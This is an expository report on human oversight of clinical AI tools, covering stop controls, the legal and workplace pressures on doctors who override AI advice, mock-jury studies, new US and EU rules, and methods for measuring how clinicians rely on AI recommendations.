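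It is better to set the delay for each action by how easily staff can reverse it than to use one delay for everything. An unnecessary blood test is a small harm, so the order could go out at once. A large volume of fluid is hard to remove once given, so it should wait until a clinician approves it. If nobody answers, a sick patient gets no fluid, so an unanswered request has to pass to a second person after a few minutes. Health facilities in California may soon have less choice, because a law taking effect in January 2027 bars them from letting AI independently perform work that requires a clinical licence, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

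Clinicians seem to prefer being asked first. Darla and colleagues showed 11 of them mock alerts that suggested a different drip fluid, and 10 preferred the version that required them to opt in. The two versions also differed in wording, and everyone saw them in the same order, so opting in may not be the only reason for the preference.

A stop control switches off a function for a patient or a whole ward. The hospital has to decide who may use it overnight and what happens to orders already in the queue. Stopping the sepsis alert might leave the ward list sorted by old scores, with nothing to show that they are out of date. Staff would discover this in a drill at a quiet time. The control also stops correct alerts, so the screen should clearly show that the system is off, and one named person should decide when to restart it.

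Keeping staff who can work without the system is the most expensive control, and the other controls depend on it. If the hypothetical hospital turned off its summariser, doctors would spend six minutes on each patient's notes instead of one, which adds 3 hours and 20 minutes a day for 40 patients. A hospital that has already cut those hours from its rota can't switch off the software without leaving notes unread.

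A clinic can add staff hours faster than it can replace lost skills. The National Union of Healthcare Workers says that Kaiser's new triage therapists spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague and generally took about a year to become fully competent. Suppose a clinic that has closed such a team receives 2,000 requests a week. At 15 minutes a call, it would need 500 hours of clinicians' time a week, or about 17 people who each spend 30 hours on the phone. Until it had hired and trained them, it could not safely stop using the software, even if its managers decided to. A clinic that still has experienced staff could run one shift a month without the software to see how close it is to being unable to stop using it safely.

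## Finding out what a refusal costs the professional

Suppose the invented hospital repairs its order screen so that every refusal takes effect in time, and its policy leaves doctors completely free to refuse. A doctor may still follow advice she thinks is wrong because she worries about what could happen if she refuses. The patient's family might sue her, her manager might ask why she keeps disagreeing with the software, or she might fall behind with her other patients.

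### Four kinds of pressure

| Pressure | Invented example | Questions to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | A doctor dismisses the banner, the patient dies, and the log shows both | Who pays for her defence? Does the vendor's contract leave every final decision to her? |
| Discipline | A nurse who held back fluids gets a written warning | What happened to the last ten people who refused? Do managers also review harm that follows an accepted recommendation? |
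| Productivity targets | Accepting takes five seconds and refusing takes six minutes | Does the target allow time for refusals? |
| Monitoring | A monthly chart ranks doctors by how often they override | Who sees the chart, and does it show which overrides were right? |

Lost time is the easiest burden to measure. If a doctor has good reason to refuse ten times in a shift, and each refusal takes six minutes of phone calls and typing, she loses an hour. If the hospital still expects her to see as many patients as a colleague who accepts everything, she has to make up that hour herself. The hospital can time how long accepting and refusing take, and lower her target to account for the difference.

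Managers' past disciplinary decisions are more informative than written policies. Suppose the hospital finds 30 cases in which a patient came to harm after a clinician refused the software's recommendation, and 30 in which harm followed an accepted one. Managers opened an inquiry into 12 of the refusals and 3 of the acceptances. Some of the gap may be fair if the refusals were worse mistakes, so a reviewer should compare similar cases. But staff see who gets called in, and they will probably conclude that agreeing with the software is safer for them.

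A hospital has good reason to count overrides, since a doctor who rejects every recommendation may be endangering patients. But the count alone can penalize the wrong doctor. About 85% of the hospital's sepsis alerts are false, so a doctor who made no mistakes would override about 85% of them. A chart that marks in red anyone who overrides more than 20% would mark her, but not a colleague who gave antibiotics to every patient. The naviHealth targets described earlier were a stricter version of this threshold. A fairer chart would show how often each doctor was right in a sample of accepted recommendations and in a sample of rejected ones.

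### What mock jurors decided when the AI was right

The best evidence on liability comes from experiments with mock jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published one in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and Bettelheim (2026) covered it for Axios on 23 November in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

The researchers recruited 1,334 US adults. About half read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, leaving the patient with permanent brain damage. The rest read about one who missed a lung cancer, and that patient died. Each person read one of five versions of the case, assigned at random, and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient or family who was suing. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for all five versions.

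| What the jurors read | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Bettelheim's article reports the 72.9% and 78.7% without the no-AI figures, which makes the effect look larger than it was. More than half of the jurors found against the radiologist even when no AI was involved. A correct flag from the AI raised that share by 16.6 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little or no protection, since the small differences between the first two rows could easily be chance.

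Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags are false removed the whole penalty in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case it reduced the penalty by 5.6 points, which may be due to chance with only about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest that jurors who hear that software makes mistakes become more forgiving of human ones. Jurors may also have reasoned that if a tool's all-clears are wrong only 1% of the time and it still missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see.

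This gives a hospital a second use for its records of false alarms. A doctor who dismissed a sepsis alert that turned out to be true would want a jury to know how many of these alerts are false. She can tell them only if someone has measured and recorded the rate for local patients. But records can also hurt a doctor's defense. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could later find a flag that the radiologist rejected. Deleting the flags would protect careless doctors along with careful ones, so it is better to keep them and store the error rates alongside.

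In every version with a flag, the AI was right, the radiologist was wrong and the patient suffered. The experiment therefore measures the consequences of a mistaken refusal for the radiologist. A correct refusal seldom leads to a lawsuit, but the doctor doesn't know beforehand whether her refusal is correct. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and tests mainly to protect themselves.

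### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The Brown group then tested whether the radiologist's routine makes a difference. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read the brain-bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient then received a drug that can make bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, he looked at it both before and after seeing the flag.

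Of the 142 people who read about a single look, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who read about two looks. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single look, though these figures give about 41%. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the result for two looks was close to the earlier result with no AI, so the second look may cancel most of the penalty for disagreeing. That comparison is between two separate groups of volunteers, so it is less reliable than the comparison within the experiment.

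The radiologist who looked twice had also formed his own view before the software could influence it, so either difference could have persuaded the jurors. The researchers acknowledge that the early judgement might be enough by itself. This matters because the two practices take different amounts of time. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice will take longer. If a radiologist reads 60 scans a day and takes a second two-minute look at each, she spends two extra hours. If she records her answer first and looks again only where the AI disagrees, perhaps on six scans, she spends 12 extra minutes. The shorter routine also matches what these jurors read, since the second look came after a disagreement.

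The second look didn't help the patient in the story, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times, but jurors were more lenient because he had taken more care. A hospital that adopts the routine should check whether it also helps radiologists catch more bleeds, since it may strengthen the legal defence without reducing the number of injured patients.

### Advice that departs from standard care

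The radiology cases have a right answer, but doctors also disagree with AI about treatment, where it may recommend something unusual. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They repeated and extended *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a US experiment run in March 2020. The doctors stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily.

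Every participant read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. A doctor who rejected one dose gave the other, so the four versions can be grouped by the dose Ella received. These are the average ratings from the US adults.

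| Dose given | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor went against the AI | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |

Going against the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose she gave. Her rating was lowest when she rejected a recommendation for the standard dose, because she was then departing from both the AI's advice and normal practice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, she could follow only one of the two, and the ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice were about the same. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors keep real discretion in that situation.

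The German doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated rejecting standard advice lower than accepting it, by 0.72 points. This is relevant to the idea that a court with expert advisers would ignore the software. For the same nonstandard dose, these doctors rated going against the AI about three-quarters of a point lower than following it, but for the standard dose the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

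Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as good news for the use of AI, since malpractice law need not stop doctors from following it. The same results are a mild warning for anyone trying to protect refusals. Every average in the US table is above 4, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant thought even the lowest-rated refusal was something a careful doctor might do.

### From mock juries to courts

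*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) names the lack of detail as the main limit of the *NEJM AI* study. Mock jurors read a short description at home and answer a question, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and argue with each other before reaching a verdict. A good expert witness might explain the AI's false alarms better than a single percentage could, or the other side's expert might persuade jurors to discount them.

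The experiments also begin after the harm has happened, so they can't measure how often a refusal leads to harm, how often harm leads to a claim, or how much patients receive. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the injury, which is often the hardest thing to prove in a real case. Most claims settle privately or take years to reach a verdict, which is why the Brown group used invented cases. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents on AI and malpractice in radiology. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of verdicts, but the differences between versions are more useful because the same shortcuts affect every version.

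Doctors can fear the legal consequences of overriding an AI even without a legal precedent. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, 21 (32%) were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. The true share among similar radiologists could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. Twenty of the 65 agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. A hospital can use an anonymous survey to ask its own staff whether they have the same legal concern and whether it has ever changed what they did.

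#### Blame for hospitals and vendors

Hospitals also have something to lose. Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action, when AI was involved than when a doctor had acted alone. These reactions were weaker when the doctor and the AI had worked together interactively. This gives a hospital a selfish reason to let doctors question the software. But it could try to get the same benefit from a doctor who only clicks "approve", so someone still has to check what the doctors do.

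In other research, which Bettelheim quotes from *JAMA Health Forum*, Johns Hopkins researchers wrote that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is because people assume that whoever uses the software controls it. The two findings are compatible, since AI can increase a hospital's share of the blame and still leave the doctor with the largest share.

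Contracts can push responsibility the same way. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Nearly every vendor could add such a clause at no cost. A buyer who finds one should ask whether the doctor can see enough and has enough time to make the decision that the contract assigns to her.

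### The AMA's proposed shield

On 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy to seek laws protecting doctors from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If a defective product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the doctor. The policy has no legal force until a legislature acts on it.

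Bettelheim describes a further protection for doctors who use a product as intended but whose patient is still injured by it. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for harmful errors. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association had published a brief a week earlier that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities.

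The case for the policy is strongest where the doctor can't check what information the software used. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which is close to what happened with the half-page summary. It also makes sense to hold a hospital responsible for a tool it forces on its staff, since it chose the tool and could have tested it. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are already concluding that the companies behind AI systems are responsible for what the systems do.

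Broad legal protection for clinicians who reject an AI's advice is harder to defend. Suppose a radiologist dismisses a correct AI flag without opening the scan, and the patient suffers brain damage. The vendor can truthfully say that its software worked. If the law also protects the radiologist, the patient has nobody to claim against except perhaps the hospital. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argued that a clinician who ignores a well-tested tool without a reason fails in her duty, and protection without exceptions would cover her too. If doctors were also protected when they followed the AI, they would have little legal reason to think about its output.

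Lawmakers could protect reasonable refusals more narrowly by specifying that disagreement with software is not by itself proof of negligence, and by requiring that a jury which hears about the AI's flag also hear the AI's error rate. A patient could still sue over a careless refusal. The mock-jury results give the error-rate requirement some support, because hearing the rate removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case, but its weak effect in the cancer case suggests that it won't always be enough.

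### California's new law and the bill that failed

California's Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, puts a duty on employers from 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgement when a clinical decision support system informs care. The law defines such a system as AI that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to help with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

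The sepsis alert clearly fits that definition. The summariser might not, because the law exempts automated systems for communications and documentation that don't involve professional judgement. A hospital could argue that a summary is only documentation, and a patient could answer that choosing which six months of a record to show a doctor involves a lot of judgement. If the hospital won that argument, the law would not cover the product that most influenced the invented prescription.

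It is also unclear how the law would treat batch approval, in which a doctor approves many outputs with one click. Suppose a hospital's software drafts 40 orders overnight, and a doctor signs them all the next morning in under a minute. The law bans AI from independently performing functions that require a licence, but the hospital would reply that a licensed doctor signed. The outcome would then depend largely on the duty to preserve judgement, which two law firms describe differently. Sheppard describes it as a duty to preserve the professional's *ability* to exercise judgement, which the doctor arguably had, since she could have opened any order. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), the duty is to ensure that a professional *does* exercise judgement, and 40 signatures in a minute would hardly satisfy that. Neither firm mentions a minimum review time or a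 limit on how many outputs a doctor may approve at once.

Even before a court settles this, an auditor can record how many orders each click approved, how long the doctor had them open and how many the doctor changed. If doctors approve 40 orders at a time and never change one, she can plant errors to test whether they notice, as with the drafted replies to patients.

Professional licensing bodies do most of the enforcement. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over a doctor's violation, and Holland & Knight describes violations as unprofessional conduct. That could put the risk on the wrong person. A doctor who signs without reading because her managers set a target that leaves 90 seconds for each patient has still broken her professional duty.

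A second bill, Assembly Bill 2575, would have directly banned employers from retaliating against workers who used their professional judgement in deciding whether to rely on a decision support system. Workers could have complained to the state's labor commissioner. The bill would also have stopped those who develop, select or deploy such a system from arguing that a professional's failure to override it relieved them of responsibility for the harm. In the invented case, this would have kept the vendor and the hospital from using the night doctor's signature as their defence.

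Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Holland & Knight, he objected that its "solely based on" standard of evidence was impractical and that the labor commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both objections have some merit. An employer who punishes a nurse for refusing will usually have another reason to offer, such as lateness, and somebody has to decide whether her refusal was medically sound. But a medical board or an independent clinician could advise the commissioner, so the second objection looks like a reason to amend the bill. Newsom praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them.

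Two other new laws fill part of the gap. From 1 July 2027, Senate Bill 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. If the invented hospital's chart flags a doctor for too many overrides, a manager will need other evidence before acting, such as a supervisor's review. The law helps less if the supervisor relies on the same chart. Senate Bill 503, in force from 1 January 2027, is mainly about bias, but it also requires developers to give hospitals documentation on how their systems perform. A hospital could ask for this to include false-alarm rates, which mock jurors found persuasive.

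### Authority under the EU AI Act

European Union law goes further in describing what an overseer needs. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override or reverse what it produces, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), who quote this wording in *The EU AI Act*, expect most diagnostic tools, decision support systems and triage algorithms to count as high-risk. Breaking these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

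For a doctor who refuses the AI's advice, the important words are "authority" and "support". A doctor with a working stop button and a target for low overrides has the design that Article 14 requires, but she arguably lacks authority. Support could reasonably include the six minutes that a refusal takes. Neither article covers lawsuits or forbids an employer to discipline someone who overrides too often, so much will depend on how national regulators interpret those two words. Hospitals may need the regulators' help. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

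They give August 2026 as the date when the high-risk duties would become enforceable, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, which should include most AI that counts as a medical device. A hospital that installs a sepsis alert before the duties apply can still write both articles into the contract and its own staff policy, and add the protection against discipline that the articles lack.

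## Measuring reliance and judging the whole system

By now the invented hospital knows which contributions its staff can name, which refusals take effect and how much of a burden refusing puts on the doctor. It still doesn't know how much the two systems change care, or whether patients are better off. A doctor who gives antibiotics after the red banner appears might have given them anyway. To measure the systems' influence, the hospital has to find out what care would have been like without them.

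### Comparing care with and without the system

The easiest way to measure reliance is to record the doctor's judgement before the AI's output appears and again afterwards. If she writes "no sepsis" and changes her answer after seeing the score, the output probably changed her decision. Once the correct diagnosis is known, the hospital can also tell good changes from bad ones.

This works only if she would have assessed the patient anyway. A judgement recorded at the bedside comes too late to measure the effect of an alert that sent her there or a ward list that put the patient first. If she has read the half-page summary, it has already influenced her "first" judgement. Writing an answer down may also make her more reluctant to change it.

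Ordinary records sometimes show a clinician's judgement both before and after the AI's advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviews 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. In 118 cases (8.0%), a risk in the first version of the notes was gone from the final version. In 115 cases (7.8%), the model gave actively harmful advice. An unchanged note doesn't prove that the advice had no effect, since a clinician can change the treatment without editing the note.

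Randomised display avoids some of these problems. The software calculates an output for every patient but shows it for only a random half, and the hospital compares what happens to the two halves. This measures the average effect of showing the output, including any influence that nobody noticed, so it suits the summariser. It can't show which individual decisions changed. It also assumes that the software doesn't affect the care of patients whose outputs are hidden, which may be false. Moving one patient up the ward list delays others, and a doctor who has seen many alerts may start looking for sepsis in patients whose alerts are hidden.

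Researchers can reduce this spillover by randomising clinicians or whole wards instead of patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinical officers in 16 Kenyan facilities to use the record software with or without a language model. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failures within 14 days did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers found no safety problem and concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

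A single hospital may have too few patients for such a trial. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the average share of patients with the outcome and *d* is the difference the trial should be able to detect. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the alert raises the share of sepsis patients who get antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 70%. It needs 16 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.10² = 364 sepsis patients in each group, or 728 in total. Since 2% of its patients develop sepsis, it would have to include about 36,400 patients, and more if it randomised wards.

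Hiding a sepsis alert also raises an ethical problem if staff already believe it saves lives. With a staggered introduction, every ward eventually gets the system, in a random order. While some wards are still waiting, the hospital can compare the change on wards that have started with the change on wards that haven't. The results might look like this invented example.

| Typical time to first antibiotic | January | March | Change |
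| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wards that started in February | 100 minutes | 80 minutes | −20 |
| Wards still waiting | 102 minutes | 94 minutes | −8 |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the alert would appear to save 20 minutes. Wards without it also got 8 minutes faster, perhaps because winter had ended, so the better estimate is 12 minutes. This assumes that both groups of wards would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more believable with ten wards than with two. The 12 minutes also include the effect of any training that came with the software. Once every ward has the alert, the hospital can no longer use this comparison to learn whether the effect lasts.

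### Two ratios for reliance

A trial can show that a system helps on average without showing how doctors used its advice. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 to measure how people use such advice. Bjelogrlic and colleagues adopt that paper's account of appropriate reliance. Calculating either ratio requires a judgement made before seeing the advice and a known right answer.

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first judgements that the clinician corrects after right advice.
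- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first judgements that the clinician keeps after wrong advice.

Suppose doctors at the invented hospital review 1,000 old cases and answer yes or no to whether each patient had sepsis. They then see the system's answer and decide again. The doctors' first answers are right in 800 cases, and the system's are right in 860.

| First judgement and advice | Cases | Right at the end, group A | Right at the end, group B |
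| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| Only the AI right | 120 | 78 | 78 |
| Only the clinician right | 60 | 39 | 51 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 857 | 869 |

Doctors in group A correct 78 of 120 wrong judgements and keep 39 of 60 right ones, so both ratios are 65%. Their final accuracy is 85.7%, better than their own 80% but slightly worse than the 86% they would get by always copying the system. Group B also corrects 78 but keeps 51 of the 60 right ones (85%), and reaches a final accuracy of 86.9%. Perfect reliance would give 92%, because the doctors and the system are both wrong in the remaining 80 cases.

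These totals assume that doctors never change their minds when the system agrees with them. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question but may not hold exactly. If group B's doctors changed 12 of the 740 answers that they and the system both had right, group B would lose its advantage over group A.

The pair beats the AI alone only if enough of the doctors' refusals are right. Group A refuses the advice in 81 cases: 42 in which the system was right and 39 in which it was wrong. Group B refuses it in 93 cases, and 51 of those refusals are right. In general,

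pair's right answers − AI's right answers = right refusals − wrong refusals

so when every mistake counts the same, doctors add something to the system's accuracy when more than half of their refusals are right. A hospital can follow that share on old cases much more easily than it can run a trial.

However, it needs many cases. Only 60 of the 1,000 cases are relevant to self-reliance, so group A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 76%, given the 65% observed. A hospital can include more cases that the system got wrong, provided it then weights the results to match the usual mix of cases.

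How often doctors agree with the system is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. Group A agrees with it in 919 of the 1,000 final answers, but in 820 of those cases the doctors had given the same answer before seeing the system's advice. The advice changed 99 decisions, 78 for the better and 21 for the worse. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) developed measures of influence that go beyond agreement for this kind of reason. It applied them to 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, whose alignment with the AI reached 81%.

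### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors, as Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues found in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The trial's 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, each physician worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to get either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, and those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

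Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, gives average scores of 73.3% for physicians whose AI advice contained errors in three of the six cases and 84.9% for those whose advice had no errors. He puts the gap at 14 points, presumably after a statistical adjustment, since the plain difference is 11.6. He also attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, explains that the trial compared erroneous advice with error-free advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI. It also can't show how much the training helped, because both groups in the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, were trained. It does show that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to erroneous advice, even when they were free to ignore it.

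*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians who rely on bad advice can still learn from what happens to their patients. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the treatment worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

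| | Treatment works | Treatment does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovered if treated | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered if untreated | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

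When the treatment worked, the labels led physicians to withhold it from patients who needed it. The average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, which would have meant about five fewer recoveries. When the treatment did nothing, physicians still thought it worked fairly well for both groups. People make that mistake without AI too, especially when most patients recover anyway, so the effect of the labels is the difference of about 20 points between physicians' judgements for the two groups.

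In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without treatment. Staff who treat nearly every patient with a red banner have the same problem. A hospital therefore has good reason to compare groups deliberately instead of expecting doctors to notice from experience that an alert is wrong.

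Vinas and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how reliable a physician thought the AI was, though they measured this only in the first experiment. They also acknowledge that following the label may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had not been told whether the AI had been validated. On a real ward, they would have had a history, an examination and several possible treatments to consider. The experiments show most clearly that a label can outweigh evidence when a physician has little else to go on.

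### Doctors who ignored right advice

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), found the opposite problem, which they call disuse, where clinicians stick to a wrong judgement after receiving correct advice. They combined six simulation studies in which more than 300 medical professionals interpreted knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy images. In every study the clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI usually set to about 80% accuracy, and then gave a final diagnosis.

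When the AI contradicted them, clinicians kept their first answer 72% of the time. The pooled results imply that they corrected only about a third of their wrong answers after right advice, but kept more than four-fifths of their right answers after wrong advice. These shares are rough conversions from odds, and the slightly different pooled figures in the paper's text and table give similar results. On the invented hospital's 1,000 cases, such clinicians would get about 83% right, compared with 80% on their own and 86% for the system.

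Dermatologists showed an even stronger preference for their own judgement in *Psychological factors influencing appropriate reliance* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). When they classified skin lesions, their relative AI reliance averaged 10% and their self-reliance 86%. At those rates, about 804 of the 1,000 cases would end with the right answer, compared with 800 before any advice. Dermatologists with more medical experience relied on the AI less.

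Cabitza and colleagues still found a benefit. They give the rise in accuracy as 3.5 percentage points in their results section but 2 in their abstract. In two of the studies, accuracy rose even though the AI was less accurate than the average clinician, because advice can be useful if it is right in the cases the clinician gets wrong.

They also propose a single score for appropriate reliance, which was 28% across the studies, and they class anything under 30% as poor. This score isn't comparable with Schemmer's ratios because its denominator includes every case, even those where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. Those cases usually count as successes only if the clinician's confidence moves in the right direction. A group that handled all 180 disagreements in the invented test perfectly would score 18% if nobody's confidence changed, which counts as "insufficient" in the paper.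 A hospital that adopts the score should report Schemmer's two ratios beside it.

The experiments had conflicting results on whether doctors rely on AI too much or too little, and when the doctors made their first judgement may explain some of the difference. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study saw the label before they decided, while those in Cabitza and colleagues' studies had to commit to a judgement first. Requiring a first judgement protects a doctor's independence but may also make her slower to accept a correction. A hospital that introduces this requirement should therefore measure both ratios before and after.

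In the invented example, helping clinicians accept good advice deserves more effort than helping them resist bad advice. Raising the share of clinicians' errors that the AI corrects by ten percentage points would give 12 more right answers per 1,000 cases. Raising the share of right answers that clinicians keep despite bad advice by the same amount would give 6, because cases in which only the AI is right are twice as common as cases in which only the clinician is right. Different stakes could reverse this priority, for example if the AI's errors were mostly missed cases of sepsis.

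### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Some doctors stop using AI before they have any advice to accept or reject. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of Shaked, a system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial covered 1,138 patients, and one of two parallel units could use the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs to be clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

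Over the four weeks, use fell from 68% to 30%. The odds that a doctor would open the software also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. If a doctor opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift and this rate of decline held, she would open it for about 10% eight hours later. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

Yesil attributes the fall to tiredness. That may explain the fall within a shift, but doctors may also be busier later on or see patients whose main decisions have already been made. Tiredness doesn't easily explain the decline over four weeks, which looks more like fading novelty or doctors learning when the tool was worth opening. The cause matters because shorter shifts wouldn't help if doctors had found the tool unhelpful.

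Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the system, a difference that could be due to chance. In July 2026, Technion UK (2026) had reported much larger benefits for what appears to be the same system at Rambam hospital in Haifa. The system's developers said it had cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. The measures may differ, and the two-unit comparison was small and lasted only four weeks, but a buyer should give it more weight than the developers' figures because one of the units didn't have the software.

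A tool can also have little influence even when staff read its output. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes software that predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. Physicians still waited for test results or a specialist's agreement before they acted, and the wards often had no room. The predictions informed staff but did not change when patients left the department. Such a tool would pass a refusal test, but a hospital may reasonably question paying for it.

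### Whether AI alone would do better

A viewpoint in *JAMA* in August 2026 argued roughly that if doctors ignore good AI advice and follow bad advice, perhaps hospitals should leave the doctors out. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that the viewpoint came from medical ethics and health policy researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, along with Neal Khosla, head of Curai Health, and the investor Vinod Khosla. They predict that AI alone will probably give better care in "cognitive" medical work than physicians will, whether or not the physicians use AI. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who depend on it lose skills, and they think AI may be ready for many such tasks by 2030.

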